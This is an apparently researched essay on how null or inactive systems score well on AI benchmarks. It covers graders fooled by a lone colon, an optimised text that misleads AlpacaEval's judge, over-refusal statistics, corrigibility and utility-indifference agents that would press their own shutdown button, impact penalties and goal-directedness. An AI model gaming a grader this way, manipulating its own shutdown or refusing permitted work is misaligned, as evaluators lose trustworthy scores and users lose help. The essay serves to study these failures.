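Real models do fail this way. In one set of trials, every record Llama-3.3-70B submitted was incorrect, yet it averaged 0.523 under the original rule.

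ComtradeBench also lacked task validity, because the software around the model repeated failed downloads, removed the duplicates and submitted the result, leaving the model to fill in a few blanks. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8. The script fetches the records, so it isn't a null system, but it doesn't use the judgement that the benchmark was supposed to measure.

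Zhang and colleagues then gave those decisions back to the model and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models then scored from 0 to 0.974. In a separate trial with seven models, correcting only the scoring rule did not separate the models, because their submissions were byte-for-byte identical. Giving the models the decisions under the old rule did separate them, but that rule still gave marks for worthless submissions.

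A program can also pass without doing the task if the grader only checks whether the response contains the right text. In τ-bench, 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks are graded by checking the response for text from the database, so a program can pass them by printing the entire database every time. A program that always gives this response scores 40% on the airline tasks, because it also passes the impossible ones.

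Other benchmarks do much better. Zhang and colleagues classified the scoring rules of nine, partly by running them and partly by reading their code. Only ComtradeBench based its score entirely on the submission's form and the submitter's own report, while six mainly checked the final answer or result. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model can write correct instructions to other software. On 400 of its questions, a call with empty arguments failed every time.

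### A colon as the answer to an arithmetic problem

Many benchmarks and training programmes use a language model as the grader, because people grade slowly and simple text matching rejects correct answers with unusual wording. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies graders that receive a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and reply yes or no. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained gets a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

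Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and contained only stock openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no solution. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them.

They then tried ten fixed responses on five sets of questions. The responses were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, two stock openings and the word "Solution" in four languages. None contains an answer, so every "yes" from a grader is an error. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each grader output "yes". The first two columns of figures are for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The last column gives the highest rate for any response on any set.

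| Grader | A colon (GSM8K) | "Let's solve this problem step by step." (GSM8K) | Average over all responses and sets | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 89.2 | 86.6 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 84.8 | 85.5 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 53.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.0 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
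| o1 | 16.9 | 37.3 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Omni-Judge | 17.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier | 0.7 | 0.4 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Master-RM-32B (repaired) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 |

Outcome validity fails here because a passing grade no longer shows that the program solved the arithmetic problem. Task validity holds because solving the problem still takes arithmetic.

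These graders look reliable on ordinary answers. Zhao and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with human verdicts on 500 responses, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88, although it accepted two-thirds of the empty responses. A developer who tested it only on real attempts would have found little wrong. The designers of the essay-grading software that gave high marks to gibberish missed its flaw in the same way.

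Some obvious fixes were unreliable. Zhao and colleagues had the grader reason step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts. This lowered the average error of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Banning a list of phrases would also do little, because phrases similar to a stock opening can get credit too. GPT-4o marked "mental process" correct on 16.1% of the arithmetic problems.

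Showing the grader only the response and the reference answer, without the question, greatly reduced errors in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average error on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. On NaturalReasoning, which has more open questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Zhao and colleagues also caution that a grader often needs to see the question to judge responses to open questions like these.

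Their main fix was to train graders on examples of the failure. They randomly picked 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. For each question, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only the first sentence, which usually just describes what the solution will do, and labelled it wrong. They added these examples to the original set and trained two graders on the result, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added examples, but the errors almost disappeared, even for responses that were only punctuation. The smaller grader's agreement with people was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's, so it wasn't simply rejecting every response.

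The extra examples account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, an earlier grader, was trained from the same model as the smaller grader, Qwen2.5-7B, but only on the original 160,000 examples. That training cut the average error from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the extra examples cut it to 0.1%. The extra examples made more difference to the worst-case error, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

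### A constant text that misleads the judge

The null model with the 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 took far more work to create than a response containing only a colon. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a judge picks the better of two responses, the submitted one and a reference model's. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* used a 2023 preview version of GPT-4 as the judge. The 86.5% is a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts the share of wins to offset the judge's preference for long responses.

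The researchers first submitted texts with statements that they were accurate and complete, or with instructions to the judge to rate them highly. These had win rates below 1%, so such statements and instructions alone were not enough to win.

They then wrote a text that imitates the layout used to show the judge the two responses, so the judge loses track of where the submission ends and compares something other than the real responses. This text had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8% without answering any prompt.

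The researchers used a computer search to find the rest, a string of characters placed in front of the text. A program made random changes to the string, tested each version with the judge on a few practice instructions, and kept the one the judge was most likely to prefer. For AlpacaEval, the search used ten practice instructions from a different public collection and ran for 384 steps. It didn't use any of the 805 test instructions, but the string worked on them anyway because it depended on the judge's behavior, not on the instructions.

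At the time, the best verified real model on AlpacaEval had a length-controlled win rate of 57.5%. Similar texts scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best real model scored 82.6 and 8.96 respectively. AlpacaEval's designers had added length control to make the score harder to game, but it raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short.

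Outcome validity fails again because a win no longer means that the judge was given a better response, even though following 805 different instructions takes ability.

The optimised text is as inert as the colon, but someone tuned it to score well, while nobody designed the colon to pass for a solution. Models give blank or broken responses whenever they fail to answer, so a high floor score for those responses can distort a benchmark's results without any cheating. The optimised text affects the results only if somebody submits it.

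The newest graders in Zhao and colleagues' tests were o1 and Claude 4, so neither study measures the judges that benchmarks use in late 2026. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published since 2020 and reported significant vulnerabilities, but this general finding doesn't give a rate for any current model.

Better models don't reliably solve the problem. Among the Qwen2.5 graders, the error rate was lowest for the smallest model, which was also nearly useless as a grader. It rose for slightly larger models, fell for those of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and rose again for the two largest. Claude 4 Sonnet made far fewer mistakes than GPT-4o on the school arithmetic problems, but on MATH, a set of harder problems, it accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of them, compared with 29.0% for GPT-4o. Anyone who relies on a newer judge can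 test it for this problem by submitting a blank space and a colon as answers.

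## Why can an inactive system score best on safety?

The silent customer-service program passed the tasks where the right result was no change. No change is always the right result for many safety criteria, because they list things a system must not do, such as cause harm, disturb its surroundings or resist shutdown. A system that never acts meets all of these criteria, usually vacuously, meaning that the situation they cover never arises. A rock, for example, never resists shutdown because there is nothing to shut down.

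A room with no robot in it should satisfy someone who only wants her vase to stay intact. But if she also wants a robot to tidy the room, a robot with a flat battery will get full marks on a score that counts only broken vases, because that score doesn't measure tidying.

### How corrigible is a rock?

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, for instance by changing its goals or shutting it down. They expect most capable agents to resist correction by default, because an agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by continuing to run, and so has a reason to prevent its shutdown.

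Soares and colleagues study an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have written a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, as a first attempt at stating what they want. The agent picks the actions with the highest expected utility, so the programmers have to adjust the function until the agent also treats the button properly. Soares and colleagues list five conditions that the adjusted function should meet. A rock has no utility function, so the table restates these as conditions on behaviour.

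| Condition | Does a rock meet it? |
|---|---|
| Shut down when someone presses the button | Yes, since it is never running |
| Don't prevent anyone from pressing the button | Yes |
| Don't cause the button to be pressed | Yes |
| Build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too | Yes, since it builds none |
| Otherwise, pursue the programmers' stated goal | No |

The rock fails only the condition that requires some work. Soares and colleagues point out that it is easy to make a simple program stop when someone presses a button. It becomes difficult when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button or talking its programmers out of pressing it. Removing the capability would avoid the problem without solving it, and the last condition rules that out.

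It also makes the other four hard to meet. Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility for its normal work. If the programmers give it 4 units for shutting down when the button is pressed, it gains by keeping people from pressing the button. If they give it 15, it gains by getting people to press the button, perhaps by doing damage on purpose. Giving it exactly 10 removes both incentives in this simple case.

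Usually, though, the value of the normal work keeps changing. Soares and colleagues therefore examine utility indifference, a method that gives the agent a reward on shutdown equal to what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The agent then works normally until the button is pressed, and shuts down when it is. But suppose its normal work earns a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its own button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the reward is 10. The shutdown reward is then also 10, so the agent builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would remove a device that pressed the button on heads. It also won't give up even the smallest amount of reward to make sure that the machines it builds obey shutdown commands.

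This agent fails three of the five conditions, and the rock meets all three. By a simple count, the rock wins by four to two. That is a poor way to rank designs, because the condition the rock fails is the only one that gives anybody a reason to build the thing. (At least one later design comes with a proof that it meets all five conditions, under explicit assumptions.)

*Simplifying Corrigibility*, a blog post that responds to the 2015 paper, argues that the paper's list of conditions mixes corrigibility with usefulness. It defines corrigibility by the second condition alone, which is that the agent doesn't try to prevent its own shutdown. On this view, an AI that never acts may well be corrigible, but it is useless. This seems a reasonable definition, as long as whoever scores the system checks its usefulness separately.

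But some safety requirements call for action. Soares and colleagues' informal definition says that a corrigible system should tend to repair safety measures that break, such as the shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers. A rock does neither, so an inactive system is guaranteed to pass only requirements not to do something.

### When a penalty for side effects rewards doing nothing

*Simplifying Corrigibility* treats the building of dangerous new agents as one harmful action among many, and suggests changing the whole utility function to favour small, reversible effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study a way to do this in reinforcement learning. At each step the system receives

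task reward − β × deviation,

where the deviation measures how far the world has moved from some baseline state, and β sets how much that matters.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box across a room and loses β for each unit of deviation it causes. The shortest route breaks a vase, which counts as a deviation of 2, so the trip scores 1 − 2β. If the robot stands still, it earns no reward and changes nothing, so it scores 0. Standing still therefore scores higher than taking the shortest route when β exceeds 0.5.

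The designer wanted the robot to walk around the vase. Say the detour takes longer, which cuts the reward to 0.9, and the robot has to push a chair aside, for a deviation of 0.5. The detour is then worth 0.9 − 0.5β. It beats the short route when β is above about 0.07 and beats standing still when β is below 1.8, so a wide range of values works. But if the detour means moving most of the furniture, for a deviation of 1.9, no value of β makes it the best option. The robot breaks the vase when β is below 0.5 and stands still when it is above. In general, some value of β makes the careful route best only if that route earns more reward per unit of deviation than the careless one.

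Designers often start with a heavy penalty and reduce it in steps until the system does what they want. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn that the useful range can be so small that a single step skips it, going from a penalty that produces inaction to one that allows unsafe behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this difficulty in small simulated worlds by trying eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that did best on a hidden function representing the designer's true preferences. That function is the goal *g*, which the designer of a real system doesn't have.

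Whether an inactive system avoids a penalty depends on the baseline, the state against which changes are measured. One option is the world's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues test this in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, the world can't return to its starting state, so even an idle robot is penalized. If the meal counts as a deviation of 1 and the penalty has weight β, the idle robot scores −β. A robot that earns no reward but takes the sushi away scores 0. In the experiments, two of the three measures of deviation led the robot to take the sushi off the belt.

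A second baseline, called inaction, is the state the world would be in if the system had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the robot has no reason to interfere with lunch, and the penalty for doing nothing is always exactly zero. But in another test, the robot gets a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With some measures of deviation, the robot lifts the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

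Krakovna and colleagues got their best results with a baseline that compares each action with doing nothing for just that step. This penalizes the robot once for each change, and the robot gains nothing by undoing it. Inaction still incurs no penalty, because they define it as an action with the same effect as turning the system off for one step.

Comparing a system's effects with what would happen if it did nothing is a bad standard when switching off is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, a system judged by this standard would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

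Lindner and colleagues also describe "inaction incentives" that get stronger as a system gets better at prediction. Almost any movement will eventually change the weather in some detail. A system that could predict this would count every action as a large deviation, and would do nothing unless the penalty weight β were small. With a small β, however, it might do real damage. In their view, the measure of deviation has to separate bad changes from harmless ones, which takes some knowledge of what people value. Their example is a chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of its waste. The plant may end up using a process that produces little waste, most of it toxic, instead of one that produces more waste that is harmless. Adjusting the penalty doesn't solve this, because a heavier one shuts the plant down and a lighter one leaves the risk of toxic waste.

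Recent work with language models shows the same trade-off, though less starkly. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. Penalising this harm cut it from 43.9% to 24.1% among the risky favours, but the share of favours that the agents did also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The harm figure appears to be a share of the favours done. If so, the agents must also have become more careful or more selective. Feedback about what their earlier actions had broken seemed to help the agents choose safer methods while still doing favours.

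*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts while the system runs, which addresses the problem of choosing β. It also offers formal guarantees on the rate of violations. But a system that does nothing will normally commit no violations, so anyone who relies on such a guarantee still needs to know how much work the system does.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 leading models on 201 office tasks. The models made changes that the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. An idle program would score 0% on the first measure, the best possible result. It would have no score on the second unless it completed some tasks.

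### Refusing every request

A chatbot that answers every message with "I can't help with that" is also a null system. It will never explain how to make a bomb, but it also won't explain how to stop a frozen program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", where Python is a programming language. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that look similar, which researchers call over-refusal.

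In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured two error rates in 21 models. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that it answers with unsafe text. A refusal counts as safe output, so a system that always refuses has a harmful compliance rate of zero. The table gives results on OR-Bench, a test that includes harmless prompts with alarming wording. The table's last row follows from the definitions.

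| Model | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts answered unsafely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |
| A program that always refuses | 100 | 0 |

When systems are ranked only on harm, the program that always refuses ties for first place and beats Qwen-2.5-7B, which is almost as safe and far more useful. When the ranking also counts how many harmless prompts each system answers, the program clearly loses to Falcon-3-7B, which also scores zero on harm but answers over 90% of those prompts.

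Refusing more often doesn't reliably make a model safer. Airavata-7B refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of unsafe answers to harmful ones was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially useless for predicting how it handles harmful prompts. That is a little strong, since a moderate relationship could easily go undetected with only 21 models, but frequent refusals were not a sign of safety in this sample.

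The over-refusal figures are probably more trustworthy than the harmfulness figures. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, which agreed closely about refusals of harmless prompts but much less about which answers were harmful. They tested only open-weight models, most of them small and old by late 2026, so the figures don't describe the leading commercial systems.

### Passing because the system is too weak to fail

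A model can also pass a safety test by trying to do something dangerous and failing. The best evidence on this comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which measured how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. It gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most, and it captured 71% of the variation. The paper then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety score, with every safety score arranged so that higher means safer.

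The table shows some of the results. Ren and colleagues didn't test a program that returns nothing, so the last column is a deduction from what each score counts.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability | A program that returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | Few correct answers about dangerous biology | −0.88 | Best possible |
| Sycophancy | Rarely repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | Best possible |
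| Discrim-Eval | Making the same decisions about different groups | 0.33 | Best possible |
| TruthfulQA | Correct answers where people often hold false beliefs | 0.81 | Worst possible |
| ETHICS | Correct judgements about everyday moral situations | 0.82 | Worst possible |

WMDP also covers chemistry and computer security, where the correlations were −0.81 and −0.86. On all three topics, the weakest models looked safest because they answered the fewest questions correctly.

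If the question is whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon, its ignorance is a good reason to pass it. But the pass is not evidence that the developer's safeguards work, or that a more capable successor will pass too. Shutdown tests have the same weakness. Soares and colleagues argue that a simple system leaves its shutdown button alone because it can't think of disabling it, and that this reason disappears as systems improve.

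Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" for the opposite error, in which developers present a gain in capability as progress on safety. This can easily happen with TruthfulQA and ETHICS, because larger models usually score higher on them even without any work on safety. Ren and colleagues judged that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability.

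Their correlations come from models of 2024 and earlier, and may well have changed. Al Hasan and Biswas's later audit suggests that refusal, at least, depends more on how developers train a model after its initial training than on its size. Over-refusal on another benchmark stayed fairly high from Llama-2-7B (6.6%) to Llama-3.1-8B (8.6%), while it stayed low across generations of Qwen models. But the difference between the families wasn't statistically significant, because the audit covered so few generations of each.

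### Building a system without agency on purpose

So far, a non-agent's high safety score has been a problem for anyone who wanted a capable agent, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want a capable system that isn't one. They argue that the gravest risks from advanced AI come from combining great ability with the pursuit of goals, since agents with almost any goal may try to preserve themselves and gain power. They propose Scientist AI, which explains the world without trying to change it.

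The system has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Unlike a rock or a chatbot that always refuses, it gives different answers to different questions, so it isn't a null system. But its answers should depend only on the question and the evidence, not on the effects the answers will have. That makes it a non-agent in the working sense, so it would fail a rule that let only agents pass, because it works as intended.

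Bengio and colleagues describe three uses for Scientist AI. Scientists could use it to compare theories and design experiments. Developers could use it in research on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the probability is above a limit people have chosen.

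Much of the proposal concerns how to prevent the system from developing agency. The developers would fix a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the real world, so it can't do better in training by influencing events. They could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist. For example, if a published election forecast can change the result, an ordinary predictor might improve its accuracy by choosing a forecast that causes the predicted result. A system that predicts how the election would go without any forecast can't do this, but it loses some accuracy because the real voters will have seen the forecast.

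The usual objection to non-agentic AI is that agents are more useful, so companies will build them anyway. Bengio and colleagues accept much of this, saying that many human tasks would require agency and that the leading companies are already building general-purpose agents. The guardrail is partly their answer, but it helps only if the companies install it and set a sensible limit.

A good predictor can also easily become part of an agent. An investor could list a thousand possible trades, ask how likely each one is to make her rich, and have a short script carry out the one with the highest probability. The predictor still doesn't choose anything for its effects, but the combined system does, and it would pick a different trade if the effects changed. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the predictor could withhold answers that would influence the world in unethical ways.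 That might stop some of these uses, as long as the investor can't remove the second copy.

The researchers who proposed Scientist AI have so far argued for its safety from its design. They expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it. Testing whether it is safe would require counting both the harmful actions that get past the guardrail and the harmless ones it blocks, since a guardrail that blocked every action would let no harmful ones through.

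## Can any object be described as pursuing a goal?

Bengio and colleagues want a capable system that doesn't pursue goals, so they need a way to tell whether a system pursues one. Checking whether it acts as if it were trying to achieve something isn't enough, because any behaviour achieves some goal perfectly, so even a rock would pass the test.

### How a rock maximises being a rock

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* shows how to construct a goal that fits any policy. The reward is 1 whenever the system does what π would do in that situation, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows π earns the maximum reward at every step, and any departure from π earns less, so π is optimal.

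Suppose a rock can be in one of two states, on the shelf or on the floor, and that there are two actions, stay and move. The rock always stays, so the recipe gives these rewards:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| On the shelf | 1 | 0 |
| On the floor | 1 | 0 |

Over ten steps, the rock earns 10, an object that moves once earns 9, and one that moves at every step earns 0. The rock therefore maximises the reward for staying where it is. This small world allows four fixed policies, and for each one the recipe produces a table of rewards under which no other policy does better.

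The same trick works when all we have is a record of what a system did. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the system could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above every other. A reward of 0 for everything is even simpler, since it makes every policy optimal. Abel and colleagues describe this as a classical result in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a system's reward from its behaviour.

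Every system "acts as if it maximises something", so every null system gets full marks on this criterion. Meeting it is also no evidence of a goal. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and here both probabilities are 1. Someone who thinks a machine has a 30% chance of pursuing a goal should still think so after learning that its behaviour maximises some function.

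Shah was arguing against a narrower claim, that a very intelligent AI would maximise expected utility and would therefore pursue goals in a dangerous way. The first step rests on coherence arguments, which show that an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a strategy that some other strategy beats. Shah objects to the second step, since maximising some utility function is compatible with any behaviour. He leaves open whether people will build goal-directed systems for other reasons. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates the argument with a creature that just twitches, but disputes Shah's conclusion. In either case, the argument shows only that this test can't identify goals, so some things may still have them.

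### What an observer has to decide first

Abel and colleagues find a similar difficulty in every part of the concept of agency. They adopt a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before checking each of these properties, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

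They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that could count as part of the person or of the surroundings. They illustrate the source of action with a wrecking ball knocking over a wall. The wall does the falling, but the energy comes from the ball. Which things count as sources depends on the variables in the observer's causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.

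An observer needs a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Without one, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C counts as having that goal, and a rock counts as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether something is adaptive also depends on which changes count. A fixed policy gives different actions in different states, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change.

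The table applies the four choices to a stone rolling down a hill.

| Property | The stone has it if the observer | The stone lacks it if the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | treats the stone as a separate thing | treats the whole hillside as one system |
| Source of action | starts the model with the stone already rolling | includes the child who pushed it |
| Goal | accepts any goal that fits | accepts only goals that improve predictions |
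| Adaptation | counts each bounce off a bump as a response | counts only changes in how it responds to bumps |

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, a stronger claim than their examples support. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but a police officer who measures a car's speed relative to the road has a good reason for choosing the road. Similarly, the builder who wants a device for a thousand houses has a reason to draw the boundary around the thermostat and leave out its designers. The argument may also apply to much more than agency, since whether a heap of stones is a wall depends on similar choices. Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof and a precise definition of a frame to later work. At a minimum, it seems right that anyone who reports that a system is an agent should state the frame.

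### The stone that craves cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises a formal measure on which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for that goal. The standard example is a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese.

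They first replace the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so its best available behaviour is indistinguishable from random behaviour. They accept that the measure may already deal with this case, because it gives no credit for a goal that a system can't affect. In their next, harder example, the mouse returns but a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes. Its choices lead to different states that all have the same value, so whether it "affects" the outcome depends on how the modeller describes the situation.

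They also ask how detailed a goal is. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just a full stomach, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. An experimenter who swaps the cheese for bread can rule out some of these possibilities, but others will always fit the mouse's behaviour.

Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because very different weights can achieve the same goal, though they allow that the classifiers might be at fault. The classifiers were also only trained to tell two goals apart, so their failure doesn't show that it's impossible to detect whether a network has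 a goal at all.

They conclude that such measurements describe how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. The examples seem to support a weaker claim, that an experimenter can be unsure exactly what the mouse wants. She can still be confident that it wants something involving the cheese, because it changes course when she moves the cheese, while the stone does the same thing wherever the cheese is.

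Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions. They would prefer to study systems in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without identifying a goal. But a stone is extremely persistent, so the simulation would have to include conditions that call for a change of behaviour.

### When a goal predicts better than physics

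The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to tell when describing a thing as having goals is useful. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) defends the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The physical stance means predicting it from physics. Someone can take the intentional stance towards a lectern and correctly predict that it will stay where it is by assuming that it wants to be there. Dennett answers that the physical stance does just as well for the lectern (*7.2 Dennett and the Intentional Stance*). He counts a thing as having beliefs and desires only if the intentional stance is necessary for predicting its behaviour reliably and in detail.

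*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples and later turns the idea into a formal measure. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path more easily. The thermostat is on a "knife edge" because the mechanical rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the set temperature". The third example is a game-playing computer. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a very long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and useful.

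A resting rock fails this test too, because "it will stay there" predicts everything that its supposed goal does.

One objection is that whether something has beliefs may depend on who is predicting its behavior. *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University page, illustrates this with Martians whose physics is so good that they can predict the closing Dow Jones figure days ahead from the movements of particles. They never need to treat a stockbroker as having beliefs, so to them people would be no more believers than a thermostat is.

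Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A broker can place the same order by telephone or in writing, and the particles move differently in each case. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, makes a related point about animals. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs. These cases share a goal, but no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so Bennett's condition would count against saying that it pursues a goal. This is a good answer to the Martians because the variety of mechanisms doesn't depend on how clever the observer is, although people could disagree about what counts as one mechanism.

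Another problem is that good predictions don't establish agency in the working sense. AlphaGo's trained policy network would probably keep playing the same way if someone changed the rules so that the loser won. Assuming that it wants to win predicts its moves well only while the game resembles the one it learned.

### Allowing only simple goals

Shah's recipe works because it can copy any behaviour, however complicated, into the reward. Orseau and colleagues consider a rule that gives complicated goals a lower starting weight. A description ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight.

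Suppose the rule "always stay" takes 10 bits to describe. A goal made by Shah's recipe has to include those 10 bits, plus perhaps 15 more to specify that the system gets a reward for following the rule. Its weight is then 2<sup>15</sup>, or about 33,000, times smaller. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so watching the rock for longer will never change that ratio.

This rule does not exclude the zero reward, which is about as simple as a goal can be. But Orseau and colleagues also assume that an agent chooses at random among equally good actions. Under the zero reward, a rock with two actions has a probability of ½ of staying at each step. The probability that it stays for 20 steps in a row is then about one in a million, compared with 1 under "always stay".

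Together these rules exclude the rock, but the result depends on how the observer measures simplicity. For example, one version also penalises a description for the computing time it needs. Orseau and colleagues warn that if this penalty applies to mechanisms but not to agents' planning, everything may look like an agent. They suggest doubling the length penalty on goals to compensate, which is sensible. A preference for simple goals also counts against agents with complicated ones. A person whose wishes would take a book to write down might look more like an elaborate mechanism.

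### Allowing only goals about outcomes

Shah's recipe also needs a reward for the actions themselves. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a blog post, accepts that any policy is optimal for some such reward, but argues that coherence arguments aren't about this kind of goal. The post considers goals that assign value only to the state of the world at some final time.

Suppose an object can reach both the shelf and the floor from either place. The rock stays wherever it is. Staying on the shelf is optimal only if the shelf is at least as good as the floor, and staying on the floor is optimal only if the reverse is true. The rock's policy is therefore optimal only if the two places are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal. The same reasoning applies to all four policies.

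| From the shelf | From the floor | Something that behaves this way | Final values that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | A rock at rest | Only equal values |
| Stay | Move | A cat that likes the shelf | Shelf better, or equal |
| Move | Stay | A rock on a steeply tilted shelf | Floor better, or equal |
| Move | Move | A child who keeps climbing up and jumping off | Only equal values |

This restriction excludes the resting rock, but it includes a rock that slides off a tilted shelf. It also excludes the child, who has a goal but cares about jumping, not about where she ends up.

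The observer also has to decide what the rock could have done. A real rock can't climb onto a shelf or leave a level one. If staying is its only option, then staying is the best available option whatever the values are, and the rock passes again. Seeing the rock in only one place doesn't rule out a goal either, because a rock that has always been on the shelf fits the goal of being on the shelf.

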